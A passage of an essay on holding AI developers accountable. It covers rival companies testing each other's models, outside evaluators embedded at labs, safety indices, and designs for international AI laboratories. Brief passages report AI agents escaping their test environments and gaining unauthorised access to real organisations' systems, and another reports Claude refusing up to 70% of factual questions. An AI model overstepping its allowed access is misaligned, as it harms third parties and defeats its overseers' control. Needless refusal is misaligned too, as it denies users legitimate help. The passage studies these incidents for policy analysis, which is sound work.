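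An international AI laboratory that relied on its members' contributions or guarantees would be just as well protected. If it sold access to its models, its customers could complain and leave. But some proposals would make a joint laboratory the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced systems, so its customers could not switch to a competitor. Market accountability would not apply to such a laboratory at all, and would apply to one with competitors only as much as it applies to a company.

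## Peer and public reputational accountability

Besides losing customers and investors, an AI company can find that rival companies refuse to work with it and that people who have never used its products think badly of it. Grant and Keohane treat these as two mechanisms. In peer accountability, organisations evaluate one another, and those rated poorly have trouble getting their peers to cooperate. In public reputational accountability, an organisation loses prestige, and the people who run it lose some self-esteem, when a much more diffuse audience lowers its opinion of the organisation.

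Reputation affects every other mechanism, but Grant and Keohane list it separately for cases in which damage to reputation is the only penalty available. For example, the UN's immunity blocked legal claims by Haiti's cholera victims, but Ban Ki-moon apologised after six years of damaging publicity.

Grant and Keohane expect standards without legal force to work mainly through reputation and peer pressure. Few laws yet govern how a company trains and tests an unreleased model, so much of the accountability for frontier AI development has to come from these two mechanisms.

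### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models for testing, with some safeguards relaxed. In late August both published the results under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025). Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with dangerous requests in simulations, such as planning a terrorist attack, but judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

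Rivals make good inspectors in some ways because they know where to look and have an incentive to find faults. But the companies had not agreed on a standard for passing, and each chose its own tests. The findings came too late to affect the release of the models they covered, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when they appeared.

Peers can sanction each other by ending cooperation. At the start of that same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. It withdrew cooperation to protect its business, and said it would still allow access for safety testing.

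The industry also has a standing network, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This lets the companies learn things about one another that the public can't, but the Forum does not publish judgments of its members' conduct.

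Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a group of peers with much more power. Before the United States had a central bank, banks settled payments through the New York Clearing House, an association that examined members when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the other members to settle its payments. AI companies need one another much less, and one that left the Forum would lose only some useful warnings.

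### The September exchange on pacing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry should slow the improvement of its most advanced models. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. The four did not settle how fast was too fast, or what should happen to a company that kept racing.

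In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates his plan in three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Admitting evaluators was the only step a company could take alone. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment to it in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, published the day the essay appeared.

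Embedded evaluators are meant to supply missing information. Companies already publish long safety reports, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the most important line. Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. As an evaluator, Apollo Research stands to gain from more access, but the timing supports its argument.

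Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun work. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

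OpenAI's version is weaker than Anthropic's. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but on 29 September the two companies and several rivals signed a looser pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and said the agreements met its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise.

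If he is right, OpenAI replaced a strict standard with an easier one within about two months. Anthropic had kept the stricter promise and had the clearest reason to complain, but it had no agreement with OpenAI to enforce. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, which would make it a matter for regulators and courts.

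### What the evaluators lack

Grant and Keohane's Brent Spar example shows why evaluators belong under peer accountability. Det Norske Veritas, the certification body that examined the installation, had no authority over Greenpeace. It checked Shell's figures and published its conclusion, and journalists, donors and other campaigners could then decide how far to trust Greenpeace. METR likewise cannot give Anthropic orders, so its findings matter only if other people act on them.

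Shell commissioned the Brent Spar audit, so an evaluator can be useful even when one side hires it. But the findings embarrassed Greenpeace, which could not dismiss the auditors or remove pages from their report. An AI company that lets evaluators in is both their host and the organisation they examine, so it may be able to do both.

METR published its first findings under the new arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Most companies would avoid such a public disagreement about their own safety standard. METR has said that it takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, so Anthropic had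 no payment to withhold.

The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This motive is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to build AI would work against the purpose of the exercise. But the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's word, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

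Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR fails that test. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The public disagreement in November counts somewhat against the claim that the two are too close, though it was mild. The point about revocation is harder to answer. METR needs access to do its work, while Anthropic could build its models without METR, so a breakdown would hurt METR's work more directly and would mainly embarrass Anthropic.

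Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, and in December 2025 the two companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. An auditor with such a large commercial stake in a client's product has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic admits that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, or settled how to fund them.

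Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has more power. According to Just Security, Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual cases, although it funds the Board and may ignore its broader recommendations. No evaluator has a comparable power to decide whether an AI company may start a training run.

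Peer accountability applies only partly to Anthropic and less to OpenAI. The evaluators have good information, and the companies have accepted their right to evaluate, but each company still writes most of the standard it must meet, and the main sanction is bad publicity.

### When peers protect one another

Grant and Keohane also worried that, if members had similar interests, cooperation could easily turn into collusion against outsiders in networks of officials from several countries, such as central bankers and securities regulators. Members can demand information from one another and penalise misbehaviour, but the public takes no part and seldom sees what happens.

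For more than five years, German carmakers held legitimate technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel.

Even the New York Clearing House sometimes withheld information from outsiders. *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985), by the economist Gary Gorton, describes how clearing houses stopped publishing individual members' accounts during panics and gave only combined figures. This helped calm depositors, who could no longer tell which banks were weak.

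Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a pact to slow AI development protected the public or spared a few leading companies the cost of competing, because releases would slow in both cases. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back output, so the companies would probably need the government's involvement. Publishing the agreed limits and letting outsiders verify compliance would be the best protection against a cartel.

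There is little evidence of collusion over safety so far. The leading companies compete bitterly and their staff criticise one another in public, which partly offsets their similar interests. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety documentation that rivals usually publish, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible and reckless. The following month, xAI published a model card, a short document describing the model's risks and tests.

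### Grades, promises and polls

The public can't read a laboratory's internal records, so it depends on people who collect and compare what companies disclose. Two projects regularly publish scores.

For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies on the US GPA scale. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' preparations for keeping control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so sceptics may suspect it of choosing harsh indicators, though it leaves the grading to the panel.

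*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, measures openness rather than safety. The team checks whether a developer discloses each of 100 items, such as where its training data came from and how much computing power it used, and awards one point for each disclosure.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) |
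|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 35 |
| Google | C (2.08) | 41 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | 14 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− (0.98) | 26 |

IBM, which the *AI Safety Index* does not cover, scored highest for transparency, with 95 points. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the Stanford team scored ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no incentive to lead. Concern for reputation seems to hold them to a minimum standard that is not very high.

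Promises are a better test of accountability than openness, because a company that makes a promise has accepted a standard. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could use only public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing would also have scored zero, and the public could not tell it from a careless one.

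Rost rates accountability under the voluntary commitments as "failing", the lowest of his four ratings, because companies report on themselves and nobody can impose consequences. He published this in April 2026, before METR began working inside Anthropic, so his criticism of self-reporting now applies less to that company, though his criticism about consequences still holds.

In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Many people evidently use products from an industry they distrust, so a company can have a poor reputation for years without losing much.

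### Whether a bad reputation changes conduct

The best evidence that scores can change conduct comes from the Transparency Index. In October 2023 the average developer scored 37, and seven months later the average was 58. Much of the rise came from companies giving the researchers information they had never made public, on about 17 of the 100 items each. In 2025 the average fell to 40, partly because the team had added harder questions and several secretive companies. But Meta also dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, so publishing their scores evidently did not keep them open.

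Reputational pressure worked quickly on OpenAI in May 2024, when Vox reported that the company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. Researchers' opinions probably mattered most, because AI laboratories were competing to hire them.

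Amodei says Anthropic uses this pressure deliberately. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies "become much more interested" almost every time. He has an interest in telling this story, and he names no practice or company that would let anyone check it. The story is still plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. Reputation can work against Anthropic in the same way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

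Bad news about one company can also lead another to investigate its own conduct. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Nobody had penalised Anthropic, but it would have looked much worse if someone else had found the incidents first.

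These responses were easy, since a company can publish a document or cancel a contract clause without slowing its research. When Anthropic's commitment not to train models without adequate safeguards had become hard to keep, by February 2026, the company dropped it and accepted the criticism. Public attention is also haphazard, as Grant and Keohane observed, and may miss the most serious abuses. Public reputational accountability partly constrains well-known companies, mostly on matters that are easy to fix. It hardly constrains a company whose leaders, customers and recruits do not mind a low grade.

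### Governments judging governments

States lack a superior who can punish them, so Grant and Keohane thought peer and reputational accountability were the only kinds outsiders could consistently apply to the most powerful states. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promoted by France's president, is a recent attempt to set a standard for such accountability. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

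The alerts could give signers useful information about one another. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signer decide when the standard applies, and a signer that breaks its commitments faces only embarrassment. The two governments with the most power over frontier AI have not accepted any of these commitments. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make voluntary promises, at least to the government that regulates them at home.

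Great powers have sometimes let each other check their compliance with agreements. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so it had a clear standard as well as good information. The available sanction was withdrawal, which the United States used in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Both countries were then free to build the missiles again. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would provide information but would not commit either government to a standard.

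Grant and Keohane use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of a state acting despite its peers' criticism. France, Germany and Russia could not stop the United States by force, so they tried to deny the war legitimacy. Turkey's parliament went further and refused to let American troops invade from its territory. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Indonesians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 61% in 2002 to 15% in 2003. American voters re-elected President Bush in 2004.

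Grant and Keohane argue that the failure occurred because governments had no firm consensus on what would have made the war legitimate, and because the United States had enough money, military force and domestic support to ignore foreign disapproval. The same conditions apply to AI. Governments do not agree on how much risk a state may take with it, and a country that controls the best models has something its critics want. The allies who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had good reason to complain but little they could withhold in response.

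Across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two leading powers, according to the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). A government with a poor rating may lose some influence when it proposes international rules, but the rating does not stop it from training or using a model.

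Peer and reputational accountability partly constrain middle-sized democracies such as France and Canada, which depend on their partners and dislike diverging from them. Both mechanisms constrain the United States much less. They are weaker still against China, whose government also controls much of what its public hears about foreign criticism.

### A laboratory with few peers

International bodies are easier to embarrass because they claim to serve everybody and need their members' goodwill, so Grant and Keohane list reputation among the constraints on them. But reputational pressure can make these bodies too cautious. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank to avoid building any more dams after fierce criticism of its earlier ones, even where a dam would help. An international AI laboratory might likewise shelve a useful medical model after one public failure.

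Peer accountability would depend on who could judge the laboratory's work. Its closest peers would be the companies, which would have the expertise to find its mistakes but also a commercial reason to exaggerate them. If governments gave the laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced systems, it would have no peers, and outside evaluators would probably have to rely on the laboratory to learn how its models worked.

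## Whether an international body would be the most accountable holder of advanced AI

Critics of globalisation aimed most of their complaints about accountability at bodies such as the World Bank, the IMF and the World Trade Organization. Grant and Keohane concluded that these bodies were probably the most accountable organisations in world politics. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory owned jointly by several governments would be a safer holder of advanced AI than a company or a great power.

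They reason that nobody can withdraw a mandate from a company or campaigning group that never had one. Governments create an international organisation for a stated purpose, and it still needs their money and consent. These governments can restrict it or cut its budget, and a wider audience can damage its reputation. Grant and Keohane found that only international organisations and democratic states consistently faced both kinds of pressure. They rated the constraints on international organisations as "strong", a rating they otherwise gave only to weak campaigning groups.

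Grant and Keohane's article also cites some evidence against international organisations having an advantage. In 2003 the One World Trust, a think tank, rated seven campaigning groups, six companies and five international organisations on matters such as members' control, complaint procedures and access to information. All three types had an average rank between ninth and tenth. But the trust rated procedures, not anyone's power to punish. If international organisations do have an advantage, it probably lies in their members' power to punish them.

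### From the World Bank to AI

Grant and Keohane's reasoning suggests an argument about AI that they never made themselves:

1. International bodies depend on their member states for money and authority.
2. Because of this dependence, members can credibly threaten to punish a body that misbehaves.
3. A body that held advanced AI would stay dependent on its members.
4. No company or great power depends as heavily on anyone with a recognised right to judge it.
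5. So an international body would be the most accountable holder of advanced AI.

An AI laboratory would depend on its members for money at first, but perhaps not once it had sales of its own. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European laboratory by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, expects income from licensing models and renting out spare computing power. It says that if the most dangerous models stayed on the laboratory's own computers, selling access to them could bring in more than the cost of the research. Members would then have to rely on their control of the laboratory's legal status to hold it accountable.

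Even a dependent body can escape punishment if none of its many supervisors cares enough to impose it. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and the programme became notorious for corruption. Keohane used the scandal in 2006 as an example of weak internal accountability. Most of the states supervising the UN secretariat had little financial stake in its efficiency, and many wanted jobs there for their own nationals, so they overlooked irregularities. By contrast, a member that pays for much of the budget can punish the body for reasons the others reject, as the United States has done by withholding UN dues.

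Punishment also hurts the punisher, as Keohane noted in 2003. A government that stops paying the UN loses little at home, but if its hospitals, tax offices and armed forces all ran on the joint laboratory's models, shutting the laboratory down would hurt the government at least as much as the laboratory. So the threat of a shutdown is most credible before members rely on the models for anything important.

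### A body that no longer needs its members

The claim that the body would stay dependent is the weakest part of the argument. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rapidly improved it into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army in a short time and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. Unless others checked it quickly, it would in effect become a world government.

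A board of member states might still meet under those conditions, but it could not punish anyone. Keohane's example of accountability that exists only on paper is Stalin. He was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, but Keohane said that a member who demanded accountability from him "would have had a short life expectancy".

Forethought's analysis also suggests a ranking very different from Grant and Keohane's. A company is less likely than a state or a consortium to become a world government, because its own government starts out much stronger, can watch it and can take it over. A single state is harder to stop, though other states could threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. A consortium that included the chip suppliers would be the hardest to stop, since it would have more military power and fewer adversaries. War and embargoes are coercion rather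 than accountability, but a body that can ignore them has little reason to fear weaker measures such as audits.

How quickly a joint laboratory could escape its members' control depends on how fast AI improves, which Forethought says nobody yet knows. If progress is gradual, members would keep some control through the laboratory's supply of chips. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a laboratory that lost its suppliers would slowly lose computing power. Cutting off supplies would therefore be a useful sanction over a decade, but it would have almost no effect within a few months.

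Forethought still prefers a joint project to a national one, because if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside the project. Protection would then depend on the members rather than on outsiders. Even if the members keep full control of the laboratory's staff, they become the holder of advanced AI themselves, which leaves open who can judge them.

### Three designs

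Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would make cloud-computing companies refuse any training run above a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would stop exporting AI chips to countries that did not comply. Any country could join and share in the benefits, but only a few would take part in the most advanced research.

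*Taking control* (2023), which supports the plan, promises that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of highly dangerous AI. The design doesn't justify that promise yet, because Hausenloy and colleagues set out no board, voting rule or budget, so it's impossible to say who would do the overseeing. They are much more specific about secrecy. Scientists would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for revealing classified information. A laboratory with dangerous models needs strict security, but a scientist who found that MAGIC was deceiving its members might have to break the law to warn the public.

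The European blueprint is named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory, but its design takes more account of politics. Its members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada, and its board would consist of national political representatives. The Centre for Future Generations prefers them to scientists because a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. The board would decide strategy and leave daily work to the staff, and two independent expert panels would advise it. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all full members as well as a supermajority of the founders. Members that shared technology without permission could lose their votes or be expelled.

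This laboratory, which nobody has built, would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would be an EU joint undertaking, so the EU's judges and auditors would have authority over it. Staff would have whistleblower protection, and hiding information without a security reason could end a research programme. On paper, it meets all four conditions of accountability better than the other two designs. But it would have far less money than any competitor. Anthropic alone has promised to spend roughly twenty times as much, though over a longer period.

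CERN's good record is limited evidence for an international AI laboratory. Chatham House points out that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science, and its members have had little reason to fear what it might do with its discoveries.

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western states founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5% from other members. In return for quick agreement on favourable terms, the US promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors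 appeared and the Cold War ended.

Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", nine founding countries would invest in a joint project and ban large training runs outside it unless the project approved them. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build the models. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the rules would share another 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. Any country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board.

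Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. Under that draft, if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone.

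### Seven mechanisms on one laboratory

Suppose this project released a model that criminals used to shut down hospitals in Peru, which obeyed the rules but had no seat on the board. The company that built the model might have hidden test results that warned of the danger, or the American government might have known about the danger and persuaded enough founders to approve the release anyway.

| Mechanism | If the company hid the results | If the governments knew and approved |
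|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Reaches the staff responsible, whom the company can dismiss | Does not reach them; board members who voted as instructed have pleased their superiors |
| Supervisory | Reaches the company, which the board can replace | Does not reach them; the board would be judging its own decision |
| Fiscal | Reaches the company, which the project pays | Partly; a member that voted against could refuse to finance the next training run |
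| Legal | Partly; Peruvians could sue the company, if a court would hear them | Does not reach them; the draft treaty names no court, and governments are largely immune abroad |
| Market | Does not reach it; customers in member countries have no permitted rival to switch to | Does not reach them, for the same reason |
| Peer | Partly; members' own AI institutes could test the model if the project let them in | Partly; other governments could object, but have little cooperation to withhold |
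| Public reputational | Partly; other clients might avoid the company | Partly; embarrassment matters more to the smaller members |

The company would be more accountable than any AI company is today. It would have a customer with the right to inspect its work, a contract it could lose and no founder who could overrule the customer. But the governments that hired it would face little more than criticism.

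The voting rules are partly responsible. Enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, and all the other members together would hold at most 48% of the equity, so they could never outvote the United States on a penalty for its own conduct. One remedy would be to bar a member from voting when it is accused. The UN Charter has a similar rule for some Security Council votes on disputes, though members have seldom observed it. The United States would probably refuse to join on those terms, and Forethought wants other countries to influence only a few decisions, partly to make the project acceptable to the United States.

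Forethought therefore adds two safeguards that do not depend on enforcement votes. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also keep part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Splitting the weights is a check because it requires consent in advance. A kill switch would be a sanction if the treaty specified which conduct justified using it. Without such a rule, a member could threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. A government with soldiers at the data centre might also disable the switch before anyone could use it.

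Peru would benefit from the project but have no say in it. Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal shares and half according to population, giving Peru roughly 0.05% of the equity. Peru would also get access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But the board would decide whether Peru was "in good standing", and could cut it out of all AI-related trade if it was not. So the project could hold Peru accountable, but not the other way round. Grant and Keohane made the same complaint about existing international organisations, which are accountable mainly to powerful states.

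### Bodies that advise

The international bodies in which Peru has a seat hold no advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives all 193 member states a place in the discussion, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", on its own or in the hands of malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva the next month.

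The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told that meeting that an experiment was under way on people's societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. His objection that the people who live with AI had never agreed to it reflects the participation model. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to agree on a global framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, tests and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk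 management framework within a year* (2026).

Such a framework could supply a common standard and information about conduct, two of the four conditions that are often missing. Sanctions would still depend on states, and the United States and China could refuse to impose any on themselves. The panel can warn governments but has no power over anyone who ignores it.

The most inclusive bodies have the least power, which is probably not a coincidence. Governments can let all 193 states into a discussion because it binds nobody, but they would be far more careful about whom they admitted to a laboratory with dangerous models. Forethought accepts that a UN-led AGI project would be more legitimate than its own proposal, but thinks it would be less feasible, more likely to make concessions to authoritarian governments, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

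A treaty that created a joint laboratory could still give the UN panel a permanent right to examine the laboratory's models and report to every country. Peru would then at least learn what the board had known. The right would have to be in the treaty from the start, because a laboratory with a monopoly would have little reason to grant it later.

### Compared with a state or a company

The case for a joint body is strongest when the alternative is a great power acting alone. Giving several governments real votes makes it harder for one leader to use AI to seize power at home or dominate other countries. It also gives allies a right to question decisions that the United States or China would otherwise make without them. Forethought also thinks a joint project would be more likely to share its benefits formally.

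However, citizens of a democracy might lose some control. Voters can remove a government that misuses a national AI project, and courts and legislatures can investigate it. When nine governments decide together in secret, each can blame the others. Grant and Keohane observed that the public in member countries has little involvement in holding international organisations to account. A joint project might also be slower, and it might leak more secrets because more people would have access to them.

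A company that builds advanced AI is already constrained by a government, competitors, customers who can leave, and courts that can order it to pay. A joint monopoly would face none of these except perhaps a court, if its founders created one. Its main advantage over companies is that it could slow down without losing a race. That may greatly improve safety, but it does not make the monopoly more accountable. Forethought is only tentatively in favour of a joint project, and concentration of power is among its main doubts about choosing one over well-regulated companies.

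Whether an international body would stay accountable depends largely on when its members can renegotiate. Forethought proposes replacing the interim treaty within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, because people would understand the problem better by then and could use AI to help solve it. The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes when Intelsat's members renegotiated. But it could not use Intelsat's satellites against the other members, and it still needed foreign ground stations to receive the signals. Five years after AGI, the strongest member might no longer need the others. It would be safer to settle the permanent rules, including who can punish the largest member, while every founder still has something the others need.

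The argument from dependence therefore works best for a body like the European one, which would face competitors, have to keep asking its members for money, and answer to judges. It would probably be the most accountable of the three laboratories, but it is also the least likely to hold the world's most advanced AI.

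## Which holders of advanced AI no mechanism reaches

Every holder of advanced AI is subject to at least one of the seven mechanisms. But much of the power over AI is still beyond their reach, because a mechanism can constrain a company without constraining its founder, or constrain a government without helping the foreigners that government harms.

In the grid below, "yes" means all four conditions of accountability hold, "partly" means at least one fails, and "barely" means the holder faces little more than embarrassment. The democracy and the autocracy are great powers, such as the United States and China. The international laboratory does not exist yet.

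| Mechanism | Founder-controlled company | Company with dispersed votes | Democracy facing its citizens | Same democracy facing foreigners | Autocracy | International laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Staff, not the founder | Staff; chief executive partly | Officials, not the head of government | Officials, if superiors object | Officials, not the leader | Everyone but the director |
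| Supervisory | Yes for models on sale in Europe, otherwise partly | Same | Partly | No | No | Yes, mainly for its strongest members |
| Fiscal | Partly, on public contracts | Same | Partly | No | No | Yes, while it needs contributions |
| Legal | Yes for proven harm, partly for risk | Same | Yes in the open, partly in secret | Partly | Partly, through the ICC | Partly; customers only |
| Market | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly; no if a monopoly |
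| Peer | Partly | Partly | Barely | Barely | Barely | Partly; no if a monopoly |
| Public reputational | Partly | Partly | Partly | Barely | Barely | Partly |

Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, and those votes are spread among many shareholders, whereas Meta's founder controls the company. Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between, because a trust or a foundation chooses most or all of their directors.

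The two kinds of company differ only in the top row. Shareholders have little reason to object to risks that fall on other people, so ending founder control would probably help outsiders less than a stronger regulator would.

The columns for an autocracy and for a democracy facing foreigners are almost identical. An elected government answers to its own people in ways that an autocracy does not, but people in other countries have about the same means of holding either one to account.

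### Grant and Keohane's own table

Grant and Keohane drew up a similar table in 2005 for the power-wielders of their day. It covers only mechanisms that work across borders.

| Power-wielder | Mechanisms | Strength of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| International organisation | Supervisory, fiscal, hierarchical, reputational | Strong |
| NGO | Peer, reputational, market | Strong if the NGO is weak, weaker if it is strong |
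| Network of officials from several governments | Peer | Quite weak; mostly negotiation |
| Firm | Market, reputational | Stronger for consumer brands and media firms than for anonymous firms |
| State | Peer, reputational; supervisory and fiscal only for weak states that accept supervision in return for support | Depends on its power and its ties to others; for powerful states, negotiation matters more |

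Legal accountability is one of the seven mechanisms, but it appears in none of the rows. Grant and Keohane thought that companies answered to courts and regulators at home but only to customers and public opinion abroad. That is no longer true of AI companies that sell in Europe, where the European Commission can fine an American developer or take its model off the market.

The row for states has stayed much more accurate. AI has given foreigners no new leverage over a great power, and a country with the best models may need other countries less than before.

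METR and the other outside evaluators hold no advanced AI, but they fit the row for NGOs well. METR is small, and it depends on its reputation and on the access companies grant it. It could lose both by raising a false alarm, as Greenpeace lost some of its credibility by overstating how much oil was in the Brent Spar.

### The agents that left their tests

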